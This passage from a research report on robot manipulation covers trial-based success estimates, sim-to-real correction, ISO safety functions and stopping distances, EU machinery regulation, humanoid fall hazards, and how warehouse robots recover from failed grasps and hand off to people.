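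The comparison somewhat favours Claude, which could restart the arm after a collision triggered the controller's protective stop. For the other policies, such a stop ended the trial. Under the same rule, Claude completed 94 of 108 trials, still far ahead of the other policies. Each of the 12 tasks had only nine trials, so even with a perfect score on one task, the true success rate could plausibly be as low as 66%. Claude's successful trials took 280 seconds on average, and the robot spent about three quarters of that time waiting for the model to reason. Bagherieh and colleagues call the approach "not yet practical" because of this slowness.

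A program written in advance avoids the wait. EconoTimes' *Claude Opus 5.5 Robot Programs Succeed in 221 of 240 Trials* describes a test in which Claude helped develop the programs but took no part in the trials. The interval for the success rate is 88 to 95%. Using a fixed program also means that the results apply to a specific piece of software. When Claude writes new code for every attempt, they apply to the model instead, and changing the model can greatly affect the success rate. In the simulated tests of Bagherieh and colleagues, it was 82.8% with Opus 5.5 and 35.2% with the older Opus 4.5.

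The Chinese technology outlet 量子位, in *GPT-6.2 Astra再次暴击具身模型* (2026), reports a harder test of 16 two-armed tasks, with 30 trials of each. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra completed 41.2%, up from 19.6% for GPT-6 Astra two months earlier. It also tied a knot and spread out a T-shirt, which no earlier model had done in this test. Progress is so fast that a careful evaluation can be out of date before it is published. Playground's *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026) tracks five benchmarks and finds that the share of tasks on which the best policy succeeds at least 80% of the time rose from 25% to 43% in three months.

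### Replacing some real trials with simulated ones

Simulated trials are cheap, but a simulator may be consistently too easy or too hard. Badithela, Snyder and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators*, measure this error with a few real trials and correct for it. They run the policy in many simulated scenes and also try some scenes both in simulation and on a real robot. In its simplest form, the corrected estimate is:

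average simulated score + average of (real score − simulated score) in the paired scenes

Suppose a robot succeeds in 80% of 700 simulated scenes. The team tests another 60 scenes both in simulation and in the real world, and the robot succeeds in 82% of the simulated trials and 70% of the real ones. The simulator overestimates success by 12 points in these scenes, so the estimated real success rate is 80 − 12 = 68%. The confidence interval includes the uncertainty in both the 80% average and the 12-point correction.

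The simulator must predict in which scenes the real robot does better or worse, but it doesn't have to be accurate on average, since the correction removes a constant error. With plenty of simulated trials, the method helps only if the differences between real and simulated scores vary less than the real scores do. If real and simulated scores are equally spread out, their correlation must exceed 0.5.

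Badithela and colleagues tested this with about 120 objects, mostly toy kitchen items, using 60 paired trials at a time.

| Policy | Correlation between real and simulated scores | Real trials saved |
|---|---|---|
| Trained only to pick up a tomato | 0.72 | Over 25% |
| Trained on seven objects, four starting positions | 0.59 | Over 20% |
| The same policy, three easier starting positions | −0.05 | None |

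In the last case, the interval was still valid, but adding simulated trials didn't make it narrower. The interval is valid only if the real and simulated scenes are random samples from the same collection of situations. This was only approximately true in the experiment, because the extra simulated objects came from a separate library that the researchers had filtered to resemble the real objects. *Beyond Binary Success* (2026) applies the same kind of correction to simulated scenes reconstructed from images of real scenes.

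Simulation is much less help with rare failures. Suppose the real and simulated robots both succeed in all of 300 paired trials. This shows only that less than about 1% of scenes make the real robot fail while the simulated one succeeds. A million more simulated successes can't lower that limit, because the simulator may leave out whatever causes the real failures, such as a film of soap.

Teams can also run fewer trials by choosing the test conditions they expect to learn the most from. *Active Real-World Factor-Based Evaluation for Generalist Robot Policies* (2026) selects each new condition this way and typically saves 20 to 40 trials out of 100. The exact binomial interval doesn't apply to trials chosen this way, so the estimate depends on a statistical model of how performance varies between conditions. *Sim-to-Real Betting on the E-Process* (Chen and Weng, 2026) combines simulation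 with bounds that stay valid whenever a team stops testing, so the team can stop as soon as it has enough evidence.

### Is this enough to put a robot to work?

*RL-100* argues that 1,000 successes in 1,000 trials, together with more than seven hours of faultless work in a public mall, meet the requirements for deployment. Generalist likewise says that GEN-1 makes a broad range of applications commercially viable. Their case is strong for work such as packing blocks, where a failed attempt wastes a few seconds and an upper limit on the failure rate is enough to calculate whether the robot pays for itself. Trials also include the real friction, cables and camera errors that a proof has to make assumptions about. In the rocket-nozzle study, a hardware trial, not the proof, exposed the unrealistic grip-force requirement.

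The first objection to relying on trials is that their evidence is narrow. In *How Generalizable Is My Behavior Cloning Policy?*, Vincent, Nishimura and colleagues (2024) developed a way to get lower bounds on performance from few trials, but they warn that new conditions can change performance unpredictably. Salvador sees a substantial gap between Figure's results and dependable household work. A success rate also counts all failures equally, whether the robot puts a mug down crooked or drops a kettle on someone's foot.

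Trials can justify deployment when failures have minor consequences and the work stays close to what the team tested. They are a poor basis for claiming that a robot won't hurt anyone. Suppose 300 trials without a failure put an upper limit of 1% on the failure rate, and one failure in 1,000 injures somebody. A robot that makes 1,000 picks a day could then injure someone every 100 days. The trials also provide no evidence for the assumed one injury per 1,000 failures, because they contain no failures.

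A large fleet could complete enough trials quickly. A thousand robots that each make 1,000 picks a day would complete 3 million in three days. But if the robots work among people from the start, those people bear the risk while the evidence accumulates. The company could put the robots behind fences first, but then nobody would reach in front of them, and the picks would not resemble the ones that matter for safety.

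## How do deployed robots protect people when the manipulation software is unverified?

Manufacturers generally rely on a safety system that is separate from the manipulation software and much simpler. It measures the arm's speed, position or force, or detects people nearby, and slows or stops the arm when a measurement crosses a fixed limit. The stop works whatever grasp or motion the manipulation software commands, so nobody has to verify that software for this purpose.

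Suppose an updated policy swings the arm towards a walkway at 2 metres per second, where the limit is 1. The safety controller compares the joint sensors' readings with the limit and stops the arm. It needs no information about the mug or how the policy chose the motion. But the two systems must be separate, because if the safety function measured distances with the camera that guides the grasp, one smear on the lens could cause errors in both.

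ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements — Part 1* (2025), better known as ISO 10218-1, is the international standard for industrial robots. It covers these functions, among others:

| Safety function | What it does |
|---|---|
| Speed limit monitoring | Stops the arm if it moves too fast |
| Software-based limiting | Keeps the arm inside a set region |
| Protective stop | Halts the arm when a safeguard, such as a scanner, detects someone |
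| Monitored standstill | Leaves the motors powered while the arm is still, and cuts the power if it moves |
| Stopping distance limiting | Keeps the arm slow enough to stop within a set distance |
| Speed and separation monitoring | Slows or stops the arm as a person approaches |
| Power and force limiting | Limits how hard the arm can hit or press |

Most commercial safety functions only compare a few measurements with fixed limits. This makes them cruder than shields from research laboratories, which also check each planned motion, but much easier to assess.

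### From a footstep to a halted arm

The usual sensor for a protective stop is a laser scanner, which sits near the floor and sweeps a beam across a flat area around the robot. Suppose someone walks towards an arm that is packing jars. (The timings are typical but made up.)

1. **Detection, 80 milliseconds.** The person's shin enters the scanner's field. The scanner waits for a second sweep to confirm it, so that a speck of dust doesn't stop the robot.
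2. **Signal, almost instant.** The scanner switches off the voltage on its two output wires. The missing voltage is the stop signal, so a cut cable also stops the arm.
3. **Decision, 20 milliseconds.** The safety controller registers the change and commands a protective stop. From this moment, the policy's commands have no effect.
4. **Braking, 400 milliseconds.** The motors slow the arm along its path. If it doesn't slow fast enough, the safety controller cuts the power, and spring-loaded brakes clamp the joints.
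5. **Waiting.** The arm stays still until the field is clear and somebody presses a reset button outside it.

The whole stop takes 0.5 seconds, and the person keeps walking in the meantime. ISO 13855, the standard for positioning such sensors, calculates the necessary distance with this formula:

S = K × T + C

S is the minimum distance between the edge of the field and the nearest point the robot's arm can reach. K is the walking speed, which the standard sets at 1.6 metres per second, and T is the total stopping time. C allows for a person's outstretched arm, which can be well ahead of the shin the scanner detects. For a scanner 20 centimetres above the floor, C is 1.12 metres. With a stopping time of 0.5 seconds, S is 1.6 × 0.5 + 1.12 = 1.92 metres. Adding 10 centimetres for the scanner's measurement error brings it to about 2.02 metres.

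A heavier gripper could lengthen the braking from 0.4 to 0.7 seconds, and the required safety distance would grow to 2.5 metres. If nobody extends the scanner's field to match, a person can reach the robot arm before it stops, even though the scanner, the controller and the brakes all work as certified. The formula also assumes that people walk. Someone running at 3 metres per second covers 1.5 metres in half a second, which leaves 52 centimetres, less than the length of a person's arm.

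An emergency-stop button adds a delay because someone has to notice the danger before pressing it. The EU's new Machinery Regulation (consolidated text on EUR-Lex) therefore treats these buttons as a backup for other safeguards, not a substitute for them.

### Two channels that check each other

A stop is only useful if it works when someone steps into the field, and the parts that carry it out can fail without any sign. For example, an electrical contact can weld itself shut. The robot will then pack jars normally for months, but that contact can no longer cut its power.

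Safety engineers therefore use two channels, each able to stop the arm on its own. In the example, each of the scanner's two wires leads to its own processor, which can open its own switch in the motors' power supply. The processors compare readings many times a second, and each briefly turns off its output to check that its switch opens. If the readings disagree or a switch doesn't open, the arm stops and won't restart until someone repairs the fault.

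Diagnostic coverage is the share of dangerous failures that these tests detect. A failure is dangerous if it would prevent the arm from stopping. A false alarm that halts the arm is a safe failure.

A common-cause failure disables both channels at once. For example, a power surge can destroy both processors, or a forklift can crush both cables if they share a duct. ISO 13849-1, the standard for safety-related controls, has a checklist that awards points for precautions against these failures, such as separate cable routes and different technologies for the two channels. A two-channel design must score at least 65 out of 100. If it does, the standard's calculations assume that 2% of dangerous failures affect both channels.

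For a simplified calculation, suppose each channel fails dangerously once in 100 years on average and the robot runs continuously for 20 years.

| Design | Both channels fail separately | Both fail from one cause | Dangerous failures per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| One channel | Not applicable | Not applicable | 1.1 × 10⁻⁶ |
| Two channels, no tests | Once in 600 years | Once in 5,000 years | 2.1 × 10⁻⁷ |
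| Two channels, 90% coverage | Once in 5,000 years | Once in 5,000 years | 4.6 × 10⁻⁸ |
| Two channels, 99% coverage | Once in 50,000 years | Once in 5,000 years | 2.5 × 10⁻⁸ |

With 90% coverage, each channel develops a hidden fault about once in 1,000 years. Averaged over the robot's life, the chance that a given channel is already broken is about 1%. If the other channel then fails, nothing can stop the arm. Raising the coverage to 99% makes this double failure ten times rarer but hardly changes the total failure rate, because common causes, which disable both channels at once, already account for about nine tenths of it. A third identical channel would help little for the same reason.

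Copies of the same program also make the same mistakes. Suppose both channels used the same neural network to detect people, and the network missed anyone in a dark uniform against a dark floor. Both channels would miss that person, and because their outputs agreed, comparing them would not reveal the error. Two different networks trained on the same photos could well have the same weakness.

### What a performance level measures

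ISO 13849-1 grades safety functions from performance level a, the lowest, to e, the highest. The required level rises with the severity of the possible injury, how often people are exposed to the danger, and how hard the danger is to avoid.

| Performance level | Dangerous failures per hour must be below | At that limit, one failure in |
|---|---|---|
| a | 10⁻⁴ | 1.1 years of continuous running |
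| b | 10⁻⁵ | 11 years |
| c | 3 × 10⁻⁶ | 38 years |
| d | 10⁻⁶ | 114 years |
| e | 10⁻⁷ | 1,141 years |

If only the calculated rate counted, the single channel in the example would reach level c, the two untested channels would reach d, and the two tested designs would reach e. The standard also has requirements for the circuit's structure and how engineers develop its software, so a low rate isn't enough. The 2011 edition of ISO 10218 generally required level d with two channels.

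The failure rate applies to the whole chain, so the rates of its parts are added together. If the scanner contributes 2 × 10⁻⁷ failures per hour, the controller 0.2 × 10⁻⁷ and the arm's stopping circuit 3 × 10⁻⁷, the total is 5.2 × 10⁻⁷, which is level d. A better controller would barely lower this total, because nearly all of it comes from the scanner and the stopping circuit.

Engineers calculate these rates from data about the parts because trials would take too long. To confirm level d with 95% confidence, one robot would have to run for about 342 years without a dangerous failure. A thousand robots running continuously at the limit of level d would have about nine dangerous failures a year, but each one can hurt someone only if that person enters the field before the fault is repaired.

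The stop's failure rate does not measure how well the robot grasps. A robot that packs 600 jars an hour and drops 1% of them breaks six jars an hour, even with a level e stop, because the stop acts only when someone enters the scanner's field. If a better policy cut the losses to one jar a day, the stop's failure rate would stay the same. The rate is also a poor measure of installation mistakes. If a shelf hides a person from the scanner, for example, the robot may keep moving even though the stop works.

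### Accidents inside the fence

Many of the worst robot accidents have happened to people working on a robot rather than walking past it. In *Robot-related fatalities at work in the United States, 1992–2017*, Larry Layne of the US National Institute for Occupational Safety and Health identified 41 deaths. In 78% of them, a robot moving under its own power struck the worker, often during maintenance. The count doesn't give a risk per robot, and most of the period predates learned policies.

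In November 2023, a robot that picked up boxes of vegetables in South Korea killed a worker who was checking its sensor. Its arm seized the worker and crushed them against a conveyor belt. The news agency Yonhap reported that the robot had apparently mistaken the worker for a box. Such a recognition error would normally mean losing a few vegetables, but this one was fatal because a person was within reach while the arm could still move with full force.

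Under the Machinery Regulation, if someone has to run a machine with a guard open or a protective device switched off, the mode selector must disable every other mode. Dangerous motion may then happen only under reduced-risk conditions and only while a person holds a control. Acting on a sensor, deliberately or by accident, must not set off such motion. If a machine can't meet all these conditions at once, other measures must make the work area safe.

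### The rules in December 2026

ISO published the current edition of ISO 10218 in 2025. Part 1 covers the robot, and Part 2 its installation in a workplace. The new edition makes the requirements for safety functions more explicit, adds cybersecurity, and sorts robots into two classes with different requirements. Its foreword lists these as main changes and doesn't mention machine learning.

A neural network in a safety function therefore has to meet the general requirements, which suit it badly because failure rates describe parts that break at random. A network can miss people in dark uniforms even when its processor is working correctly, and the processor's failure rate doesn't measure this kind of failure. This gives manufacturers a good reason to use learned software only for manipulation, where it needs no performance level.

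ANSI/A3 R15.06-2025 is the American adoption of both parts of ISO 10218, according to the 2025 announcement from the Association for Advancing Automation, the trade group that publishes it. The American standard gained a third part, for companies that use robots, in October 2025. According to ANSI, the American standards institute, the standard isn't a law, but inspectors use it as a reference. Its listed changes don't include separate rules for learned software either.

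European law treats learned software more specifically in the Machinery Regulation, which replaces the Machinery Directive on 20 January 2027. According to TÜV NORD's *Machinery Regulation (EU) 2023/1230*, there is no period in which manufacturers can choose between the two. A machine placed on the market today still falls under the directive.

The regulation counts software that performs a safety function as a safety component, even if it is sold without hardware. Manufacturers may assess many products themselves, but the European Parliament's *Regulation on machinery products* lists six categories that need an outside assessor, including safety components with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour" based on machine learning. It is debatable whether that phrase covers a network whose weights are fixed before sale. A policy that only chooses grasps isn't a safety component, so this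 rule doesn't require an outside assessor to examine it.

Such a policy still has to obey some general requirements. A self-evolving control system must not take the machine beyond its defined task and space, or change settings in ways that could create a hazard, even while it is learning. For example, a robot that is learning to grasp better must not learn to raise its own speed limit near people.

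The EU's AI Act would have added requirements for AI in safety functions, but a July 2026 amendment, the Digital Omnibus, removed machinery from the products to which those requirements apply directly. The amending text on EUR-Lex requires the European Commission to write equivalent requirements into the Machinery Regulation, and they must apply by 2 August 2028. EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026), from a French organisation that works on occupational risks, explains that manufacturers will therefore not need two separate assessments of the same component, but that the effect will depend on what the Commission writes.

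In *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe's Workers*, the European trade unionists Ståhl and Romani (2026) object to the delay. They imagine a forklift whose AI brake fails to recognise a colleague stepping out from behind boxes. The driver has no record that would show whether the sensors or the training data were at fault. Until the new rules arrive, manufacturers may follow standards written for the AI Act, but Ståhl and Romani argue that standards can't create protections that the law doesn't guarantee.

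Their timing argument is weaker than it looks, because the same amendment also postponed the AI Act's requirements for other regulated products to August 2028. Their point about records is stronger. The Machinery Regulation will require self-evolving machines with software-based safety systems to keep data on safety-related decisions for a year, but only so that manufacturers can show compliance when a national authority asks. That provision would not give the forklift driver a right to see the data.

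| Rules | Status | Learned software in safety functions |
|---|---|---|
| ISO 10218:2025 | Published | General requirements for safety functions |
| ANSI/A3 R15.06-2025 | Published | The same |
| EU Machinery Regulation | Applies from 20 January 2027 | Outside assessment and data records if self-evolving |
| Added EU requirements for AI in machinery | Must apply by 2 August 2028 | The Commission has to write them |
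| ISO 25785-1, for balancing robots | Committee draft in June 2026 | Not mentioned in the published scope |

### A robot that falls when its power is cut

When an arm bolted to the floor loses power, its brakes hold the joints in place, but a humanoid robot has to keep adjusting its legs to stay upright. If a protective stop cuts its power, a 70-kilogram humanoid with its centre of mass 90 centimetres above the floor falls with about 620 joules of energy. SARA shield, the research system that limits an arm's energy near people, allows roughly 0.5 joules when a blunt part hits a free hand. The energy of the fall is about 1,200 times that limit, though only part of it would go into anyone the robot landed on.

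According to a proposal published by BSI, the British standards body, existing standards leave this hazard out. ISO 10218 doesn't cover the risks of moving around, the standard for driverless trucks excludes balancing robots, and the standard for service robots doesn't cover industrial sites. Yet the proposal notes that such robots are already at work. The resulting draft, ISO 25785-1 (*Robotics — Safety requirements for dynamically stable industrial mobile robots*), was out for committee consultation in June 2026. Novanta, a component maker that takes part in the work, gives a three-year timeline from July 2025 in *How Global Safety Standards for Humanoid Robotics Are Being Built*, so publication is unlikely before 2028. The draft won't apply to homes, and a later part will deal with installation.

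A humanoid could respond to danger by standing still or kneeling. The Machinery Regulation allows this, since an emergency stop may trigger protective movements and must not create additional risks. But kneeling requires power, working legs and a program that keeps the robot balanced on the way down. That program is then part of the safety function and needs its own safety evidence. If it is a learned policy, the robot no longer has a small, trusted stop function that is separate from its unverified software. A keep-out zone as wide as the robot is tall avoids the problem, but it also removes much of the reason for building a robot that can work among people.

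Robotics & Automation News' *Interview with Generative Bionics CEO* (2026) describes a humanoid covered in a skin that senses contact and nearby objects, with a safety control system that is independent of its AI. Daniele Pucci, chief executive of Generative Bionics, the Italian company that makes the robot, argues that being clever on average is different from being safe in the worst case. The company plans its first shipyard tests for early 2027, so the design can't yet be judged on real work.

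Other people doubt that safety should depend so heavily on a stop. *Humanoid Robots Are Leaving Safety Cages. Proving Actual Safety Is Harder* (Koetsier, 2026) reports that companies expect humanoids to work without fences within 18 months. In it, Erikk Cass of iMerit, which sells training data, says that if a robot has to rely on collision avoidance, something has already gone wrong earlier in its decisions. Cass wants manufacturers to show that their robots learn from every failure. This would probably reduce emergencies, but it can't replace an independent safeguard, because robots can learn from rare injuries only after they happen. Researchers have also given standardisation much less attention than physical safety, which was the subject of most of the 121 studies reviewed in *Safety Engineering for Humanoid Robots in Everyday Life* (Sárosi, 2025).

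### Knives, hot pans and heavy loads

Limiting an arm's force protects people only if the contact is blunt. A push of 50 newtons is uncomfortable when spread over a square centimetre of padding, but will cut deeply when it is behind a kitchen knife. Stopping the arm also leaves some hazards in place. Someone can still walk into the knife, and if a robot halts while holding a pan of hot oil over a lit burner, the oil keeps heating.

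A robot arm might be harmless with a sponge and dangerous with a knife, so engineers have to assess the arm, the tool, the object and the workplace together. This is why ISO 10218 doesn't use the term "collaborative robot". An integrator could allow contact when the gripper holds a sponge and require a wide separation when it holds a knife, but the safety controller then needs reliable information about which one the gripper is holding. If that information comes from the vision software, the vision software becomes part of the safety function. Storing each tool in a holder with its own safety-rated switch is much easier, but that works for a factory with three tools, not for a kitchen drawer.

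A sudden stop can also throw the load. Suppose a suction cup 5 centimetres wide holds a 4-kilogram box from above while moving it sideways at 2 metres per second. The cup pulls with 118 newtons at a suction of 60 kilopascals. Supporting the box takes 39 newtons, and the remaining 79 press it against the cup. With a friction coefficient of 0.5, the cup can resist a sideways force of 39 newtons.

| Stopping time | Distance travelled | Sideways force | Result |
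|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 seconds | 40 cm | 20 newtons | The cup holds the box |
| 0.1 seconds | 10 cm | 80 newtons | The box slides off |

The faster stop protects someone in front of the arm better, but the box may fly out of the gripper and hit them. The Machinery Regulation requires that nothing the machine holds may fall or fly off, even if the power fails. A finger gripper can meet this requirement with a spring that keeps it closed, and a suction gripper with a valve that traps the vacuum. Both devices only maintain the existing grip, so they don't help if the policy grasped the box badly, and here a grasping error does become a safety problem. The usual remedy is to assume that the load may fall and keep people out from under it.

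Stopping can also trap someone, because an arm that halts while pressing a hand against a table may keep pressing. ISO 10218-1 therefore covers moving the arm without drive power, so that a colleague can push it away.

Gill-Lakhowal (2026), in *Physical AI Safety*, recommends that engineers define approved exits for each action in advance, since stopping midway can create risks of its own. For the pan, the exit might be to set it down on a fixed metal plate and switch off the burner. Gill-Lakhowal also recommends that engineers then test the robot by withdrawing its permission to act at random moments and comparing what it does with the plan. Random testing is a sensible way to find moments the plan overlooked, such as when the pan is tilted, but it has the same limits as any other trial.

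### Work that requires touching people

A robot that helps someone out of bed can't protect them by keeping its distance. It has to press hard enough to lift the person without injuring them, and the right force depends on where it touches them and whether their bones are fragile. It also can't simply freeze when something goes wrong, because a person halfway between bed and wheelchair may be in pain or slipping. The safest response is usually to lower them slowly, which requires power, a working arm, and confirmation that the bed is still underneath.

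ISO 10218-1 does not cover medical and healthcare robots or service robots in places open to the public. ISO 13482 covers some of these robots. Its second edition, *Robotics — Safety requirements for service robots*, sets requirements for physical contact between robots and people. That edition was a final draft awaiting approval in June 2026.

For gentle contact, such as feeding someone with a fork, a small safety system can still limit speed and force without information about the task. For lifting a person, a fixed force limit low enough to rule out injury would probably be too low to lift anyone. Designers can instead restrict how the lift is done, using a padded sling, a fixed path and a bed locked in position. Most of the safety then comes from the equipment and the staff, who can check the sling before the robot moves.

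## How do deployed robots recover from failed grasps, and when do people step in?

A protective stop can keep an arm from hitting someone, but it can't pick up a jar that has slipped out of the gripper. Warehouse robots handle such failures with a loop:

1. Software estimates how likely each possible grasp is to succeed.
2. If no grasp looks good enough, the robot leaves the item and takes another photo or moves on.
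3. Otherwise, it attempts the best grasp.
4. Sensors check whether the gripper holds the item.
5. If it doesn't, the robot tries again.
6. After a set number of failures, the item goes to a person.

This loop requires a good prediction before the grasp, a good check after it, and a real chance that a retry will succeed, but not a proof that any particular grasp will work.

### Predicting whether a grasp will work

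Amazon's Robin robots use eight suction cups to lift packages from a pile on a conveyor belt and place them on mobile robots. In *Demonstrating Large-Scale Package Manipulation via Learned Metrics of Pick Success*, Li, Keipour and colleagues (2023) describe a program, trained on about 395,000 past picks, that estimates each pick's chance of success from features such as how flat the package is and how many cups will touch it. The arm then makes the highest-ranked pick it can reach without a collision. Taking the easy packages first also uncovers the harder ones. In a comparison across the fleet, with over a million picks per method, this ranking raised the success rate from 92.3% to 93.7%.

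Even the best available grasp may be a bad one, so a robot also needs a way to detect when not to try. Joyce, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Consensus-Driven Uncertainty for Robotic Grasping based on RGB Perception*, ran three pose-estimation programs on the same photos. The robot would act on one program's estimate. A small neural network used the object's identity and the differences between that estimate and the other two to predict whether the grasp would succeed. If the programs disagree about how far away a soup can is, the fingers will probably miss it.

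The photos were real, but the grasps were simulated. The predictions were right 89% of the time for a two-fingered gripper and 91% for a hand whose fingers adapt to the object's shape. A simpler measure of disagreement scored 80% and 86%. Some of this accuracy is easy to achieve because grasps of certain objects nearly always succeed or nearly always fail. With one of the pose programs, always predicting each object's more common outcome would have been right about 74% and 83% of the time. Joyce and colleagues also reported results for the version of each network that did best on the test data, so accuracy on new photos would probably be lower.

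Even an imperfect predictor can help. Suppose 80 of 100 grasps would succeed, and the predictor correctly identifies 90% of the good grasps and 90% of the bad ones. The robot then attempts 72 good grasps and 2 bad ones, which raises its success rate per attempt from 80% to 97%. But it skips 26 grasps, 8 of which would have worked. The method fails when all three programs agree on the same wrong pose, perhaps because of glare on a shiny can.

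### Checking that the gripper holds something

| Check | What it measures | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Suction pressure | Whether the cups have sealed against a surface | A second package stuck to the first |
| Finger width | The gap between the closed fingers | Very thin items |
| Weight | The load on the wrist | Very light items |
| Camera | Whether the gripper looks empty | Transparent items, or items hidden behind the fingers |

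Amazon's shelf-stowing robot checks that it has released an item by measuring the gap between its gripper's jaws. *Stow* (Hudson, Hooks and colleagues, 2025) describes how small conveyor belts on the jaws push each item into a fabric compartment. If the gap still matches the item's width afterwards, the item hasn't gone in, and the robot pulls it back. The check is unreliable for items up to 2 millimetres thick because the jaws flex.

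The camera check by Amargant and colleagues recognised 74.7% of empty grippers, but on 518 real photos it also wrongly reported an empty gripper in 13% of those with a rigid object and 17% of those with a deformable one. GPT-4o, a general AI model from 2024, did better on empty grippers (95%) and rigid objects but worse on deformable ones.

False alarms matter more in a working robot than in this test, where 30% of the grippers were empty. Suppose only 50 of 1,000 grasps are empty. At the measured rates, the camera check would catch about 37 of them and also flag about 148 of the 950 successful grasps. Four out of five alarms would be false, and the robot might put down an item it had grasped successfully.

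### When three attempts are no better than one

If a robot gets three attempts at each item, and each attempt independently succeeds 95% of the time, all three fail with probability 0.05³, or 1 in 8,000. A warehouse that handles 10,000 items a day would pass about one item a day to a person.

Now suppose that 4% of the items are transparent bags, which the depth camera measures poorly. The robot succeeds on 10% of attempts with bags and 98.5% of attempts with everything else. Its first-attempt success rate is still 95%, but retries help much less.

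| Attempts allowed | Items left over per 10,000, independent failures | Items left over per 10,000, with transparent bags |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 500 | 504 |
| 2 | 25 | 326 |
| 3 | 1 | 292 |

Almost all of the 292 are bags. A team that measured only first attempts would see 95% in both cases and could underestimate the work left for people by a factor of more than 200.

Missed failures also worsen the figure. If the check misses a quarter of empty grippers, as the camera check did, the robot carries on with an empty gripper after about 1 in 80 first attempts (5% × 25%). It never retries those, so allowing more attempts wouldn't help.

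Hardware can also be a shared cause of failed picks. Li, Keipour and colleagues examined the picks that their program had wrongly predicted would succeed, and traced a sizeable portion to hardware problems such as worn suction cups. A torn cup lowers the chance of success for every pick that uses it, including retries, whatever the package.

A retry is more useful if the robot changes something first, such as using different suction cups, photographing the bag from another side, or removing a neighbouring package. When the stowing robot fails to stow an item, it returns the item to a rack that holds up to 32. Software later matches the item with another compartment, so one cramped compartment doesn't make every attempt fail.

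### Detecting failure during a longer task

Checking the gripper isn't enough to catch a learned policy's failures, because a robot can fold a towel badly without dropping it. Monitors like those in the rocket-nozzle study need a written requirement, and nobody has written a precise one for telling when a fold is going wrong. Researchers therefore train failure detectors on recordings of earlier runs.

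*ReAP* (Liu, Qing and colleagues, 2026) uses two scores to detect failures. One network rates the current camera image by how much it resembles images from failed runs. A second network takes the policy's next planned actions, predicts a compressed version of the image that would follow, and rates that prediction. The detector raises an alarm if either score crosses a limit set from successful runs.

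Liu and colleagues tested the detector on a real robot running the policy π0.5. They measured balanced accuracy, the average of the share of failed runs that trigger an alarm and the share of successful runs that don't, so guessing scores 50%. The detector scored 71% for folding cloth, 90% for stacking plates and 80% for picking up cubes. The policy folded the cloth successfully 60% of the time. If the detector were equally accurate on failed and successful runs, then in 100 folding attempts it would catch about 29 of the 40 failures and raise false alarms in about 17 of the 60 successes. They only logged the alarms, so the test doesn't show whether the robot could have recovered.

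A detector can also work without examples of failure. *VLA-FAIL* (Seligmann, Gospodinov and colleagues, 2026) presents one that raises an alarm if the policy's internal values look unlike those from its training data, or if its successive plans keep contradicting each other. It adds only 1 to 2% to the computing time, but it can miss consistent mistakes, such as ignoring an instruction. Seligmann and colleagues suggest adding a vision-language model for such cases. Sentinel, a monitor described in *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies*, already uses one to judge whether a video shows the robot making progress.

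### Amazon's robots

The Robin fleet handled more than 200 million packages using the learned ranking, with a success rate of 98%. At 5 million packages a day, the fleet's peak during that evaluation, a 2% failure rate means about 100,000 failed picks daily. The best method scored only 93.7% in the fleet-wide comparison, so the success rate depends heavily on test conditions, and comparing it with another company's figure would be risky.

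In *Learning to Optimize Package Picking for Large-Scale, Real-World Robot Induction*, Li, Keipour and colleagues (2025) later tried to improve each pick by shifting and turning the gripper slightly. They made a million picks with the new method and a million without it, in test cells that resemble the live system. Missed picks fell from 2.23% to 1.80%, while double picks rose from 0.84% to 0.89%. In another 4.5% of cases, the software found no pick that the arm could make without a collision, and the new method didn't change that rate.

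After a missed pick, the package usually either stays on the belt, where the robot can try again, or falls off. A person has to retrieve a fallen package, which may block the robot in the meantime. The paper doesn't report how often each happens, so an intervention rate can't be calculated from the 1.80%.

The stowing robot has a harder job because it pushes items into compartments that are already crowded. Hudson and colleagues had people review 100,000 of its attempts, out of more than 500,000 stows in a working warehouse. The robot succeeded in 85.9% of the reviewed attempts, kept hold of the item for another try in 9.3%, dropped something on the floor in 3.8%, and damaged something in 0.2%. The remaining 0.8% had other faults, such as an item hanging out of its compartment.

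Some of the drops happened when the robot attempted stows it could have declined. Elastic bands hold the items in each compartment, and a second robot pulls the bands aside. In 4.8% of stows, the bands weren't fully clear. The stowing robot continued because reaching the compartment had already taken most of the time and 60% of such attempts succeed. But these attempts accounted for 19% of the drops. If the percentages all describe the same 100,000 attempts, about 15% of stows where the bands weren't fully clear ended in a drop, compared with 3% of the others. Hudson and colleagues are developing a program that decides when to abort.

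The robot averaged 224 stows an hour, while people on the same floor averaged 243. At the robot's speed, the drop rate implies that someone has to pick up about ten dropped items an hour. One person also supplies three robots, first checking each item for damage and holding back those the robots can't handle, such as liquids.

### Remote helpers and humanoids

Plus One Robotics sells software for parcel-picking arms, along with support from remote helpers called crew chiefs. Plus One's chief executive, Erik Nieves, says in Robotics 24/7's *How supervised autonomy keeps robot arms moving* (2024) that the software requests help when its confidence is too low. A crew chief then looks at the robot's camera image and indicates which parcel to pick next, which usually takes about six seconds.

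Sometimes a person steps in because the robot shouldn't solve the problem itself. If a box bursts, an arm could pick up the loose contents one by one and send them to a sorting machine built for parcels. Plus One therefore doesn't train its software on every intervention. A second camera checks where each parcel lands. In a version for the delivery company DHL, if the arm picks up two parcels at once, the conveyor reverses and drops both into a bin for an employee.

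Plus One has passed two billion picks. Robotics & Automation News (2026) reports that one of its systems made 19,784 picks in an eight-hour livestream, at 1.45 seconds each. Nieves says that human intervention rates are falling but gives no figures. In an interview with Robotics & Automation News (2026), Christina Gomez-Terry, the company's vice president of operations, says that designers should plan for at least an hour between interventions. This design target seems to refer more to breakdowns than to six-second requests.

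Gomez-Terry also describes hoses that tear after about half a million cycles, in places the company couldn't reproduce in the lab. At the livestream's pace, a robot would reach that many cycles in about 200 hours.

Humanoid robots have a much shorter record. Humanoid Guide's *Figure AI humanoids demonstrate 24-hour sorting in livestream* reports that Figure's robots sorted more than 30,000 packages at the company's headquarters in May 2026. Figure presented the run as autonomous, and its chief executive, Brett Adcock, claimed "zero failures". If the packages were independent trials, this would put the failure rate below about 1 in 10,000. But the claim depends on whether, for example, fumbling a package and picking it up again counts as a failure.

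Other companies still plan to use remote control. Y Combinator's *InLoop Robotics* describes a startup, founded in 2026, whose remote operators take over a warehouse arm when it encounters a situation it can't handle. The company is too new to have much of a track record.

| System | Volume | Failures | Help from people |
|---|---|---|---|
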